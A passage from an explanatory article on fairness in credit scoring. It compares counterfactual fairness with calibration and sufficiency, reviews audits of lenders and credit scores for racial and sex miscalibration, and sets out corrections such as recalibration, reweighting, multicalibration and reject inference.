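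Veitch and colleagues had made a more cautious claim in 2021. They showed that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity or equalized odds, depending on the causal graph, but said that meeting these conditions does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. One reason is that the conditions compare distributions, while counterfactual fairness concerns individuals.

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1973, the university admitted about 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the women, but the difference largely disappeared within departments. The paper compares several causal definitions of fairness for this case. Under the usual assumption that nothing unrecorded affects both the choice of department and admission,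 all the definitions are consistent with exactly the same possible data. A statistical test can therefore show that admissions were unfair, but not which of the definitions admissions meet.

Despite these counterexamples, the most accurate score based on the unaffected record, P(Y=1 | R), satisfies sufficiency, because everyone with the same score has a record whose holders repay at that rate, whatever their group. It is also calibrated within groups, both among customers and in the target population. A bank's score can pass a sufficiency check and still be unfair. If it fails, the score may be unfair, too coarse or badly fitted, or the graph may be wrong.

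Sufficiency is also hard to check when the data are imperfect. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, calculated how far common fairness measures could be from their true values if a dataset had flaws such as selection bias. Across 14 standard datasets, demographic parity was the most robust measure, and measures of predictive parity were the most fragile. Like sufficiency, predictive parity compares outcomes among people with the same prediction. So sufficiency, which Anthis and Veitch recommend for selected data, is among the criteria that selection can distort most.

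### When class affects income and wealth

In lending, the "purely spurious" assumption is hard to believe. Kusner and colleagues describe a world in which prejudiced employers turn away qualified people from one group, and the resulting unemployment leads to default. In this world, class causes default, though only through employment.

Suppose 95% of people with high incomes repay their loans, and 85% of people with low incomes do. There are two groups of equal size, and employers discriminate against group 1. The table divides people by the income they would have in each group.

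| Share of each group | Income in group 0 | Income in group 1 | Best counterfactually fair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | High | High | 0.95 |
| 20% | High | Low | 0.90 |
| 30% | Low | Low | 0.85 |

A score based on actual income gives people 0.95 or 0.85 and is calibrated within both groups. But it is not counterfactually fair to the people in the middle row, because their score depends on their class. A counterfactually fair score must give them the same number in both groups, and the most accurate one is 0.90. Those in group 0 then repay at 95% and those in group 1 at 85%, so sufficiency fails by ten points. This conflict arises without selection. It is consistent with the second theorem, because the path from class through income to repayment does not run through R.

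The lender also cannot tell who is in the middle row. Half of group 1 has a low income, and the record does not show which of those people would have earned more in group 0.

Averaging a model's predictions over class does not solve this. *CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) proposes the same kind of averaging as Anthis and Veitch, but with equal weights for the two groups. It uses a simplified definition of counterfactual fairness that changes a person's class but not their record. In the example, the model's prediction depends only on income, so averaging leaves it unchanged. In tests on the Adult, COMPAS and German Credit datasets, the method reduced the difference in positive predictions between groups by at most 38%. The rest presumably remained because the groups' records differed.

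A lender could decide that differences in income are a legitimate reason for different scores, whatever caused them. Kusner and colleagues allow for such path-specific versions of their standard, which block some effects of class and permit others. If income is permitted, the income-based score meets the standard and is calibrated within both groups. But permitting income requires a moral judgement that the effects of job discrimination may count against a borrower.

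The stricter version also has a drawback. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original paper on counterfactual fairness, considers a business that is more likely to fail because the community is prejudiced against the owner's ethnic group. Silva asks whether approving a loan with a real risk of default helps the owner. Silva suggests that the lender could use the factual prediction to screen out extreme cases and the counterfactually fair score to rank the rest. Public or charitable funds, or tax incentives for banks, could also help cover the cost of failure. The bank would still need a calibrated score to estimate that cost.

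Loan data can provide evidence against the bank's graph. If the graph is right and the model has the full record, class should not help predict repayment among customers. At the lender that Coots and colleagues audited, however, a group-blind model underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers. Either class affected repayment there by a route missing from the graph, or the record lacked something relevant to repayment.

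The assumption that nothing causes both class and the record raises a separate difficulty. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a trait is correlated with class but not caused by it. They edited photographs to change a person's apparent sex, and trained classifiers to give the same answer before and after the edit. For one classifier that recognised blond hair, the share of answers that changed fell from 10.3% to 2.5%, but its violation of equalized odds rose from 47 to 51 percentage points. They attribute the rise to traits such as hair length, which differ on average between men and women but which the editing was meant to leave unchanged.

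Anthis and Veitch expect less trouble in tables of personal data, where race and sex are usually fixed from birth. For race, however, family wealth may still be a problem. A child's race does not cause the parents' wealth, but the two are correlated, and wealth can help a person repay. If a lender treats family wealth as unaffected by the applicant's race, its score can use wealth and remain counterfactually fair. But wealth might have been different if the applicant's family had also belonged to another race. Anthis and Veitch raise this ambiguity with the example of a Black defendant, and leave open whether the comparison is with a world in which he had white parents or one in which his parents had themselves been born to white parents.

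### The wrong counterfactuals from selected data

Even if everyone agreed on the right comparison, a bank might not be able to learn it from its customers' data. In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) argue that the causal models researchers usually fit to selected data produce the wrong counterfactuals. These models assume that nothing causes both class and the record, and that the unobserved factors behind each variable are independent. Together, these assumptions imply ignorability, which means that if the members of one group had belonged to the other, their records would on average look like those of the other group's actual members.

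Randomised trials justify this assumption by assigning treatments by chance. Fawkes and colleagues accept it for birth sex in a whole population, at least as an approximation, but not among people who have been through a selection process. Their main example is law school admissions. Ignorability would require that, if the men who applied had been born female, they would all still have gone to college, taken the entrance test and applied, with grades like those of the women who did apply. But some might have been deterred long before applying.

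The earlier bank example shows how this can mislead a lender. All 250 customers from A=0 had strong records, while half of the 500 from A=1 had weak ones. Class had no effect on anyone's record, but a lender who fitted a standard model to these customers would attribute the difference to class and conclude that a member of A=1 with a weak record would have had a strong one in A=0. Under this model, a counterfactually fair score based on class and record would have to be the same for every customer. The best such score is 0.917, the overall repayment rate.

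That score ignores a record that separates people who repay at 95% from people who repay at 85%. It also fails sufficiency, since customers who receive it repay at 95% in A=0 and 90% in A=1. The score based on the true graph is 0.95 for a strong record and 0.85 for a weak one, and it satisfies sufficiency. A member of A=1 with a weak record would have had the same record in A=0. The bank's data contain nobody in A=0 with a weak record, because such a person would not have become a customer.

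Fawkes and colleagues prove that any score that is counterfactually fair according to a standard model fitted to selected data satisfies demographic parity in those data. They argue that if the model's counterfactuals are wrong, demographic parity is all the lender gets. But under selection on predictors, Anthis and Veitch's theory calls for sufficiency instead, and their fair model was far from demographic parity. A bank that relied on a standard model fitted to selected data could therefore enforce the wrong criterion.

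A standard model can have the right counterfactuals if selection is absent or random. Otherwise, class and record have to affect selection in a precisely balanced way. For example, if men are on average twice as likely as women to enter the data, each woman in the population would have to be exactly twice as likely to enter if she had been a man. Fawkes and colleagues see no reason to expect such a balance.

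They turned this condition into a test and calculated its threshold for three datasets, including German Credit, which has records of 1,000 bank customers. By their figures, women were 31% of the customers but 51.6% of the German population, so an average man was about 2.37 times as likely as an average woman to be in the data. Under the balance condition, each woman would have been 2.37 times as likely to be in the data had she been a man. Her actual chance therefore cannot exceed 1/2.37, or 0.421, because no probability can exceed 1. If women with any particular record had a higher chance than that, no standard model could have the right counterfactuals.

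Fawkes and colleagues do not show that the German data exceed this threshold. It would be surprising if women with any common record had a 42% chance of appearing in a file of 1,000 people. They do show that the Adult dataset exceeds its threshold of 0.475, because its compilers kept everyone in a census database who met certain rules, so women who met them were certain to be included. They also point out that staying below the threshold is not evidence that a standard model is right, so we cannot use the German figure to decide whether such a model is right for the German data.

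The figure also rests on poor data. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the data can't be used to identify each customer's sex, though coding errors in the documentation led researchers to think they could. The loans date from 1973–1975, according to *South German Credit*, a corrected version of the dataset in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, but Fawkes and colleagues used population figures for 1994. The dataset's compilers also deliberately included far more bad loans than a random sample would contain. The case against standard models doesn't depend on this figure, because it rests on the argument about selection.

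Fawkes and colleagues leave race out of their formal analysis because they do not think ignorability is plausible for race, even in a whole population. In many Western countries, a child's race is correlated from birth with the family's education, economic position and neighbourhood. This is the same problem as with family wealth, and it arises before any bank selects anyone.

Silva agrees that selection bias is extremely important and thinks Fawkes and colleagues could have gone further, since selection often changes between a model's training and its use. But Silva rejects their claim that counterfactual fairness requires every cause of a protected trait to be protected too. The original paper explicitly allowed a score to use such causes, although it added that we should typically expect them to be protected. Silva accepts blame for the confusing wording.

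This reply defends the definition of counterfactual fairness more than its use in practice. A lender may use a model in which something causes both class and the record, but it then has to specify how the two are related, which its customer data cannot determine. Silva does not dispute that counterfactual fairness depends on a good causal model, but argues that the standard models in the literature were simplified examples used to introduce new ideas and were never part of the definition.

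Silva mainly disputes a separate claim by Rosenblatt and Witter that counterfactual fairness is basically the same as demographic parity. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) has since repeated that claim. Suppose a lender scores people by how many standard deviations their record is above or below their own group's average. If records follow a bell curve in each group, the scores have the same distribution in both, so demographic parity holds. Counterfactual fairness also requires that someone who is one standard deviation above the average in group 0 would be one above the average in group 1. No dataset can confirm this, because each person has a record in only one group.

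Silva concludes that any claim that a causal standard is equivalent to a statistical one must rest on strong causal assumptions, and says readers should check Anthis and Veitch's paper for gaps. The coarse score and the language bonus are two such gaps. Both concern how a score uses the record and remain even when the causal graph is correct.

When the data cannot identify a single answer, Silva recommends calculating the range of answers consistent with the data. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) develops a method of this kind. In the income example, a lender with data on the whole population would see that 70% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 have high incomes. Even if ignorability holds, the share of people whose income-based score would change with their class could be from 20% to 80%. It is 20% if belonging to group 1 never raises anyone's income,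 and 80% if it raises the incomes of 30% of people and lowers those of 50%.

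## What do loan records show about miscalibration between groups and between lenders?

Anyone with a lender's records can check whether borrowers in different groups who had the same score repaid at the same rate, although nobody can observe the score a borrower would have had in another group. Coots and colleagues ran this check on 79,251 three-year personal loans that an American online lender made in 2019. Software makes all of this lender's approval and pricing decisions, so a loan officer's impressions cannot explain the results. The lender does not ask about race or sex, so it estimated them from borrowers' names and locations. The table adds up those estimates.

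| Group | Loans | Share repaid | Average interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 38,070 | 89.3% | 19.4% |
| Black | 8,234 | 86.6% | 20.2% |
| Hispanic | 14,982 | 87.6% | 20.3% |
| Asian | 4,795 | 89.4% | 19.1% |
| Women | 31,383 | 89.5% | 19.6% |
| Men | 34,375 | 88.2% | 19.7% |

Women repaid more often than men but paid almost the same rate. Hispanic borrowers repaid more often than Black borrowers and paid slightly more. Two groups can have the same average rate but different mixes of safe and risky borrowers, so Coots and colleagues compared people who paid the same rate. The lender charges more when it expects more risk, so these people should have had similar scores. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted slightly less often than men. This is evidence that the lender's score violates sufficiency.

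The lender withheld its score, so the researchers checked calibration with their own group-blind model. It had all of the lender's predictors, and they scored each borrower with a version fitted to other people's loans. The model underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women, but its predictions matched the default rates of white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and of men. It may differ from the lender's model, but the comparison at equal interest rates uses the rates people actually paid, and its results point in the same direction.

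The lender earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3% on men and 9.1% on women. Yet its target returns for Black borrowers and men were among the highest. A model that included race and sex would correct the errors, but Coots and colleagues estimate that using it would raise the average interest rate for Black borrowers, a group that fair-lending law is meant to protect, by 0.8 percentage points and lower their approval rate by three percentage points.

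### Does the mix of groups explain these errors?

In the earlier income-band example, the group-blind score was furthest off for the smaller group of the bank's customers. Black borrowers took about 10% of this lender's loans. If they were also about 10% of the borrowers with each record, their scores would be off by nine-tenths of any difference in repayment between them and other borrowers with that record, while everyone else's would be off by one-tenth. This pattern fits the calibration results for race.

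The results for sex fit less well. Women and men took similar numbers of loans, so the model's errors for them should be about equal and opposite, yet it was too pessimistic about women and calibrated for men. If it was right on average, it must have been too optimistic about other borrowers. These may be the 13,493 whose sex the lender could not infer, who repaid less often than either women or men, at 87.7%.

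The group-mix explanation also requires that people with the same record repay at different rates in different groups. Coots and colleagues suggest that the legally permitted predictors may leave out something relevant, such as whether a person has friends and relatives who can help in a crisis. They say this is only one of many possible explanations, and the audit can't distinguish missing predictors from inaccurate ones. It also can't show how the model would perform on people outside the customer base, because the researchers trained and tested the model on the same lender's borrowers.

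The audit considered one effect of borrower choice, that men and Black borrowers might have been less profitable because they were better at shopping around and accepted only good offers. In a second dataset of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, 14.7% of approved applicants accepted a loan. The share was 13.4% for white applicants, 16.4% for Black applicants and 18.8% for Hispanic applicants. So about 85% of approved applicants are missing from this lender's repayment data, and the missing share varies by group.

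Coots and colleagues simulated what would have happened if every approved applicant had taken the loan they first requested. They predicted each loan's return from its size, its interest rate and the borrower's risk score, using a formula fitted to the 2019 borrowers. The gaps in profit between groups remained, so differences in how the groups shopped for loans probably do not explain them. But the simulation assumes that applicants who declined a loan would have repaid like borrowers with the same score and terms, which may be wrong if they differed in ways the data do not record. It also leaves out people who went to another lender first.

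### Scores built on nearly everyone

The errors for Black borrowers persist in scores that cover customers of all lenders, which suggests that one lender's customer base did not cause them. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) examined about 200,000 credit files from 2003 and checked them again 18 months later. Black people had fallen behind on their debts more often than white people with the same score, as Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues recount in *Credit Access in the United States* (2026).

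Bakker and colleagues repeated the test with far better data. They linked credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people, so they knew each person's self-reported race. They compared people who had a VantageScore (a rival to the FICO score) of 650 in 2016. Over the next four years, 61% of the Black people in this group fell at least 90 days behind on a debt, compared with 52% of Hispanic people, 47% of white people and 39% of Asian people. The gaps remained among people whose files showed no late payments in 2016. The gap between Black and white people was widest in their early twenties, and it narrowed by age 30 but never closed.

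In 2022, the company behind VantageScore reported that its score showed no such bias. Its analysts did not know individuals' race, so they compared zip codes with different racial make-ups. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and traced it mainly to the use of zip codes, which partly hide the gap because they mix people of different races. If 61% of Black people and 47% of white people with a given score fell behind regardless of where they lived, the rate would be 57% in a zip code that was 70% Black and 48% in one that was 10% Black. The 14-point gap between people would shrink to about eight points between zip codes. Mixing alone would not remove the gap, so residents of these zip codes probably differ in other ways too. Coots and colleagues also relied on estimates of race and warn that the true disparities at the lender they studied may be larger than they found.

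These studies test sufficiency rather than calibration because a credit score, such as 650, is not a probability. Their results suggest that credit files lack information relevant to repayment. About 91% of Americans have a credit file by age 30, with little difference between groups, so where people bank cannot be the main cause of the differences in repayment at the same score. Income, one possible missing predictor, explained only about a tenth of the Black–white gap at a given score among people in their twenties. The studies do not separate the effects of missing predictors from those of noisy ones. They also do not separate borrowers' choices from lenders' refusals, both of which affect what a credit file contains.

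Among people with a score of 650, 55% of those who grew up in the fifth of counties with the worst repayment later fell behind, compared with 43% of those from the best fifth. If a bank built a model using people raised in the best counties and applied it to people raised in the worst, it would underestimate the share who fall behind at this score by 12 percentage points. Bakker and colleagues attribute about half of the overall difference in repayment between hometowns to the effect of growing up there. Since where people grew up also affects which banks are near them, hometown could be one of the unseen traits that distort a regional bank's data. These figures count falling behind on any debt, including phone bills, so the error for a bank loan could be much smaller.

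### When records are noisy

A score can also violate sufficiency because some people's records contain little information. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied American mortgage applicants using a panel of 50 million people's credit files. The applicants' VantageScores had a 7% lower AUC for minority applicants than for others, and a 9% lower AUC for applicants in the bottom quarter by income than for the rest.

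Blattner and Nelson's simulations show that noise alone can produce what looks like biased calibration when the groups' true risks differ. Their model of a lender explains why. In simplified form, the best estimate of a person's chance of repaying is:

w × reading from the record + (1 − w) × average of the person's group

The weight w is between 0 and 1 and is smaller when records are noisier. Suppose group 0 repays at 90% on average and group 1 at 80%, and a person in each group has records that give a reading of 85%. If w is 0.8 for both, the person in group 0 has an 86% chance of repaying and the person in group 1 has an 84% chance. If group 1's records are noisier and its w is only 0.5, the second figure falls to 82.5%. The same reading therefore corresponds to a different risk in each group, even though the readings are right on average for everyone. An auditor looking at calibration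 curves could easily mistake this difference for the effect of a missing predictor.

To find out where the noise came from, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 items from each applicant's credit file. The gap in AUC between minority and other applicants barely changed when they fitted a separate model to each group, or when they reweighted the data so that both groups counted equally. About half of the gap came from differences in the kinds of credit files the two groups had. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Most of the rest came from people with no past defaults, whose first default was harder to predict if they belonged to a minority.

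Blattner and Nelson's tests concern ranking, so they don't show that group-blind models are harmless. At the online lender, adding race and sex also left the AUC almost unchanged, but it corrected the calibration.

Later work complicates both of Blattner and Nelson's main findings. According to Bakker and colleagues, the 2024 version of their study found no miscalibration among mortgage applicants, although the 2021 version reported some. Mortgage applicants have better credit than the general population, which may be why the results differ from those for everyone with a credit file. Blattner and Nelson also concluded that better prediction methods could not fix the noise. But Albanesi and Vamossy found their machine-learning model predicted default better than a commercial score for young, low-income and minority borrowers, because it handled low-quality data better. Blattner and Nelson's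 own models only matched the commercial score they studied, so they may have ruled out better methods too early.

Blattner and Nelson went further than the other studies in accounting for banks' refusals. They tracked how refused mortgage applicants repaid credit cards, car loans and home-equity loans, which was possible because more than 90% of applicants had at least one other loan. They also studied the extra borrowers whom banks approve shortly before regulators examine how well the banks serve their local communities. These borrowers' repayment shows how applicants near the cut-off perform. Neither method covers people who never applied for a mortgage, and pooling thousands of lenders hides which applicants chose which lender.

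### Refused applicants at an Australian bank

A bank without such outside records has to make an assumption about the people it refused. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) uses 7,414 personal loan applications from people new to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. It compares applicants from disadvantaged regions with all other applicants, so it is only indirect evidence about protected classes. People from those regions made 21.7% of the applications but received 19.7% of the loans.

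Loans were made on 44.9% of the applications, and 2.0% of those loans, about 67, defaulted within five months. That is far too few for a calibration curve by region. Coston and colleagues instead ran a simulation based on the real applications. They used a fifth of the data to estimate each kind of applicant's chance of getting a loan and of defaulting, then used those estimates to generate artificial decisions and outcomes. They could then train models on the artificial borrowers alone and test them on all applicants.

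Because many models can be about equally accurate but treat groups differently, Coston and colleagues set a limit on a model's average error, then searched the models within that limit for the one with the smallest difference in average score between groups. They tried this with borrowers' data alone and with two forms of reject inference, one using predicted outcomes for applicants without loans and the other using predicted outcomes for everyone. With either form of reject inference, they found models with a similar AUC to the standard model and smaller regional differences. When they tested the models only on people with loans, the regional differences looked smaller than they were among all applicants, and models trained on borrowers alone looked more accurate.

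The paper's figures for COMPAS, the criminal-justice score, show how wide the range can be. Among simple models with an average error within 1% of COMPAS's, the average score of Black defendants ranged from 0.06 below that of white defendants to 0.12 above it. For COMPAS itself, the difference was 0.19.

If a model is calibrated within each group, the difference between the groups' average predicted repayment rates matches the actual difference. If equally accurate models produce a range of predicted differences, at most one value in that range can match, and it may not be the smallest, so a smaller difference does not necessarily indicate better calibration.

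The simulation cannot test the method's main assumption, selection on predictors, because Coston and colleagues generated the artificial decisions and outcomes from the predictors alone, which made the assumption true. The method also requires that every kind of applicant have some chance of getting a loan. Real applicants got a loan only if the bank approved them and they accepted the offer. The study treats these two steps as one event, so it cannot separate applicants' choices from the bank's refusals. It also cannot detect errors caused by unseen traits or noisy records.

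### Models scored on other borrowers

A more direct test would use a model built on one lender's customers to score another lender's customers, then compare the scores with repayments in each group. The closest studies each leave out part of this test.

Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) report calibration in detail in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, but only for one American lending platform, LendingClub. They trained models on 134,804 loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The models ranked the 2016 borrowers at least as well as held-out borrowers from 2013, with AUCs between 0.62 and 0.66. But the repayment rate had fallen from 84.4% to 76.7%, and expected calibration error was between 7.1 and 8.1 percentage points.

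Multiplying every borrower's odds of repaying by one constant, chosen to match the 2016 repayment rate, cut the error to between 0.5 and 2.9 points. The model had therefore kept most of its ability to rank borrowers by risk, and its errors came mainly from predicting the wrong overall repayment rate. A lender could not have made this exact correction in 2016 because it would not yet have known how many of those loans would be repaid. Shoeibi and colleagues did not compare protected groups, so the correction may have left differences in calibration between them.

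The records also do not show why the level changed. Borrowers or economic conditions may have become worse. But the dataset includes only loans that had ended, and it does not give the date when its compilers stopped collecting outcomes. If that was before the 2016 loans were due, borrowers who were still paying on time would be missing while those who had defaulted would be included, which would have lowered the recorded repayment rate. In a second test, models trained on debt-consolidation loans ranked borrowers with credit-card loans about as well as they ranked borrowers with debt-consolidation loans. Neither test can distinguish the effects of borrowers' choices from those of lenders' refusals, or the effects of missing predictors from those of noisy ones.

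Some studies test a model on data from a different source than its training data. Didkovskyi and two co-authors (2024) trained a model on data from Experian and tested it on data from the Bank of Italy. They present the result as a sign that the model could be useful on other datasets. They aimed to sort borrowers into risk categories, which does not require calibrated probabilities.

*Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) describes nuFormer, a newer model that learns from customers' bank transaction histories. Compared with earlier models, it raised the AUC for predicting default by 1.25% in its first market and 1.81% in a second. These results don't show whether a model trained on one customer base stays calibrated on another. The developers trained the second model from scratch on transactions from the second market, and AUC measures only how well a model ranks borrowers by risk.

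Another recent approach takes a model already trained on many other tables of data and gives it one lender's records. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), these models help most when a lender has few loans or few defaults, which makes them attractive to a bank with few customers in a particular group. However, their predictions depend partly on data from outside the bank, and the review lists their calibration as a question for future research.

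Prosperity Now's *Credit Models Rank Risk Similarly but Differ in How Risk Is Segmented* summarises an analysis of 44.7 million American mortgages in which the leading credit scores ranked the same borrowers consistently but differed in calibration.

The clearest example of a test between firms comes from hiring. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) took models that predicted whether new employees at each of three firms would stay for 90 days, and applied each model to the other two firms' applicants. The six AUCs ranged from 0.473 to 0.514, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Nothing suggests that credit models transfer this poorly, since a missed payment means much the same at every bank. But a group of lenders could run the same kind of test, and they should add calibration curves for each protected group, because the study measured only ranking.

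### Data that would isolate the choice of bank

None of these studies isolates the effect of borrowers' choice of bank. Kozodoi and colleagues approved applicants at random to study a lender's refusals, but this method still leaves out everyone who applied elsewhere.

With credit files that name each loan's lender and record the same predictors for everyone, an analyst could build a model on one bank's borrowers and check it against similar loans that other banks made at the same time. Blattner and Nelson already linked borrowers to 6,954 mortgage lenders. If the first bank's approval rule used only recorded predictors, the analyst could apply it to the other banks' borrowers and remove those the first bank would have refused. Any remaining error could come from borrowers' choices, but also from differences in loan terms or in how the banks treat late payers.

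Separating the effect of choice from these other causes requires some randomness. A loan marketplace could ask each applicant which bank they prefer, then send the application to a bank chosen by lottery. Some of a bank's new borrowers would have picked it themselves and others would not, but all would have faced the same approval rule and terms. If the two sets repay at different rates when protected class and score are the same, people's preferences help predict repayment in a way the model's score does not capture. Missing predictors and noisy records could still cause miscalibration between protected groups, but they would create a gap between the two sets only if they were related to people's choice of bank. Applicants would have to agree in advance to take the loan if approved. Otherwise, some would turn down a bank they did not want, and the remaining borrowers would again be partly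 self-selected.

At a repayment rate of about 90%, such an experiment would need about 3,500 loans in each set, for every combination of protected group and score band, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points. The online lender in the 2025 audit made only about 8,200 loans to Black borrowers in a year, across all scores.

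## How can a lender detect and correct the error?

A lender needs information about people outside its customer base to correct a score that is wrong for them. It has the predictors for applicants it refused but doesn't know whether they would have repaid, and it has neither predictors nor outcomes for people who never applied. Other data can supply some of the missing information.

| Source | What it adds | What is still missing |
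|---|---|---|
| Files on refused applicants | Predictors | Repayment |
| Credit bureau records | Predictors for most adults, and how they repaid other loans | How they would have repaid this bank's loan |
| Loans pooled with other banks | Repayment by people who borrowed elsewhere | People to whom nobody lends |
| Census data | The mix of groups, ages and incomes | Credit records and repayment |

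Bureau records are especially useful because they contain outcomes, such as how a refused applicant repaid a car loan from another lender. But that loan had different terms, and such outcomes exist only for applicants whom another lender approved. Experian's *Reject Inference and Underwriting* describes a weaker method that many lenders use. They use the bureau record from the time of the application to predict how the refused applicant would have repaid, which adds predictors but no outcomes.

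### What a lender can detect without new outcomes

A lender can start by testing whether its customers differ from the target population. It combines the two sets of records and trains a model to predict which set each person came from. If the model does no better than guessing, the two populations have similar predictors. If it does much better, the traits it relies on show where they differ. Shoeibi and colleagues mention a 2022 study that used this technique, called adversarial validation, on LendingClub loans. According to the study, mixing loans from different periods can leak information into the comparison.

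This test compares only predictors, so it misses traits that the lender doesn't observe. A calibration check by group also misses them, although it will catch some of the errors of a model that doesn't use group membership as a predictor.

The right correction depends on the cause of the error.

| Cause of the error | Correction that can work | What the lender needs |
|---|---|---|
| A group-blind model and a different mix of groups | Reweighting, for the overall rate only | The mix of groups in the target population |
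| The wrong kind of model | A more flexible model, reweighting, or calibration across many subgroups | Some customers of every kind |
| Repayment has changed for everyone | Recalibration | Recent outcomes |
| Refusals that depended on unseen traits | Random approvals, or a joint model of approval and repayment | Money to cover losses, or something that affected approval but not repayment |
| Unseen traits that affected who applied | Recalibration on other lenders' loans | Outcomes for people who did not choose this bank |

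### Recalibrating on a sample from the target population

Recalibration keeps the model but replaces each score with the repayment rate of people who have that score in a new sample. One common version, isotonic regression, also requires that the new scores never reverse the order of the old ones.

In an earlier example, a bank attracted people with savings, which its model had no data on, and the model gave a score of 0.93 to people who repaid at a rate of 90% in the wider population. If the bank lent to 400 randomly chosen people with that score and 360 repaid, it could change the score to 0.90, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. Recalibration is the most dependable correction because the bank would not need to know that savings had caused the error. However, the sample has to come from the target population, because recalibrating on existing customers would leave the score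 at 0.93.

Somani and colleagues tested recalibration on the advertising system described earlier, in which a filter had made well-calibrated scores unreliable. They fitted an isotonic map to about 500,000 advertisements that had passed the filter. In a live test, the expected calibration error for advertisements that passed the filter fell from about eight percentage points to 3.1 in one region and 2.3 in the other. They advise refitting the map periodically, because corrected scores change which advertisements get through. A bank's corrected scores would likewise change whom it approves.

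Their problem was easier than a bank's because they fitted the map to the same kind of advertisements they then scored. A bank has outcomes only for people who passed its own screening, but it wants accurate scores for everyone else.

A single recalibration map also cannot correct the error in every group if borrowers with the same score repay at different rates in different groups. The lender could fit a separate map to each group, but applying the maps would require using each applicant's protected class.

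### Reweighting

Reweighting needs no new outcomes. It counts each customer more or less heavily so that the customer base resembles the target population:

weight = share of the target population with this class and record / share of customers with this class and record

In the earlier income-band example, group 0 made up 90% of the customers and repaid at 95%, while group 1 made up 10% and repaid at 85%. To match an evenly split population, the bank gives each customer in group 0 a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each customer in group 1 a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The group-blind score then moves from 0.94 to 0.90, which matches the repayment rate of the population as a whole but is off by five points for each group. Reweighting has increased the error for group 0 from one point to five.

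Large weights also make the estimate noisier, because it depends heavily on a few people. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

For 1,000 customers in the income band, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 360. This means the bank's 1,000 loans provide roughly as much information as 360 equally weighted ones.

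Reweighting assumes that selection depends only on the predictors. It also requires some customers of every kind, because weights cannot make up for a group with no customers in the data. Where these conditions hold, it helps most when the model has the wrong form, like the straight line fitted earlier to three levels of debt. A flexible model that used both class and record would already be right, so reweighting would only add noise.

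### Calibration across many overlapping subgroups

A bank has to know its target population in advance to reweight its data. A bank that plans to sell its model, or to expand into places it has not chosen yet, does not know that population. It could instead try to make the model accurate for many possible populations at once.

A lender that checks calibration for one trait at a time can miss errors that affect combinations of traits. Suppose a bank's customers divide equally into young renters, young owners, older renters and older owners. The scores are four points too low for young renters and older owners, and four points too high for the rest. The average error is then zero among young people, and also among older people, among renters and among owners. But if the bank opens a branch near a university and nearly all the new applicants are young renters, their scores will be almost four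 points too low on average.

The remedy is to check overlapping subgroups, including combinations such as young renters. The analyst finds the subgroup with the largest average error, adjusts its members' scores, and repeats this until no subgroup has an error above some small limit. More generally, the analyst chooses a set of weighting functions c and requires that, for each of them:

average over customers of c(X) × (Y − f) ≈ 0

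A subgroup is the special case in which c is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The general condition is called multiaccuracy. Multicalibration is stricter and requires the condition to hold at each value of the score.

In 2022, Kim, Kern and colleagues showed that a model of this kind can give good estimates for populations that nobody had in mind when building it, a property they called universal adaptability. The reason is short. Let w(X) be the weight that would turn the customer base into some new population. Under selection on predictors:

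average error in the new population = average over customers of w(X) × (Y − f)

If w is one of the functions the analyst has already checked, the right-hand side is close to zero, so the bank gets the benefit of reweighting without calculating the weights. *HappyMap* (2023) explains that multiaccuracy is enough for this result, which concerns averages. *Multi-CATE* (2024) stresses that the result holds only within a broad class of shifts. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends the analysis to weights outside the set of checked functions, where the possible error depends on how far w is from the nearest function in the set. It also shows that multicalibration itself carries over to some extent.

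The method guarantees less than its name suggests. Ten yes-or-no traits define 1,024 combinations, so a bank with 10,000 customers would have fewer than ten people in the average combination. The method also can't correct a score that ignores group when people in two groups have the same record but repay at different rates, because a single score can't match both rates. If people entered the data because of an unseen trait, the equation for the new population no longer holds.

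### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

In the most common form of reject inference, the analyst assigns an outcome to each refused applicant, then trains a model on accepted and refused applicants together. The crudest version counts every refused applicant as a defaulter. Another scores them with a model trained on accepted applicants and counts those who score above a cut-off as having repaid.

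A third version, parcelling, groups applicants into score bands and lets the analyst assume that refused applicants are riskier than customers in the same band. If customers in a band repay at 80%, the analyst might assume that refused applicants in that band would repay at 70%, and randomly mark 70 of every 100 as repaid. The ten-point difference is a guess, and the scores improve if it is right. If the analyst assumes no difference, the new labels mostly repeat the model's existing predictions.

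Unsurprisingly, researchers disagree about the value of these methods. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some attribute any benefit to chance, while others consider reject inference good practice that can moderately improve a model.

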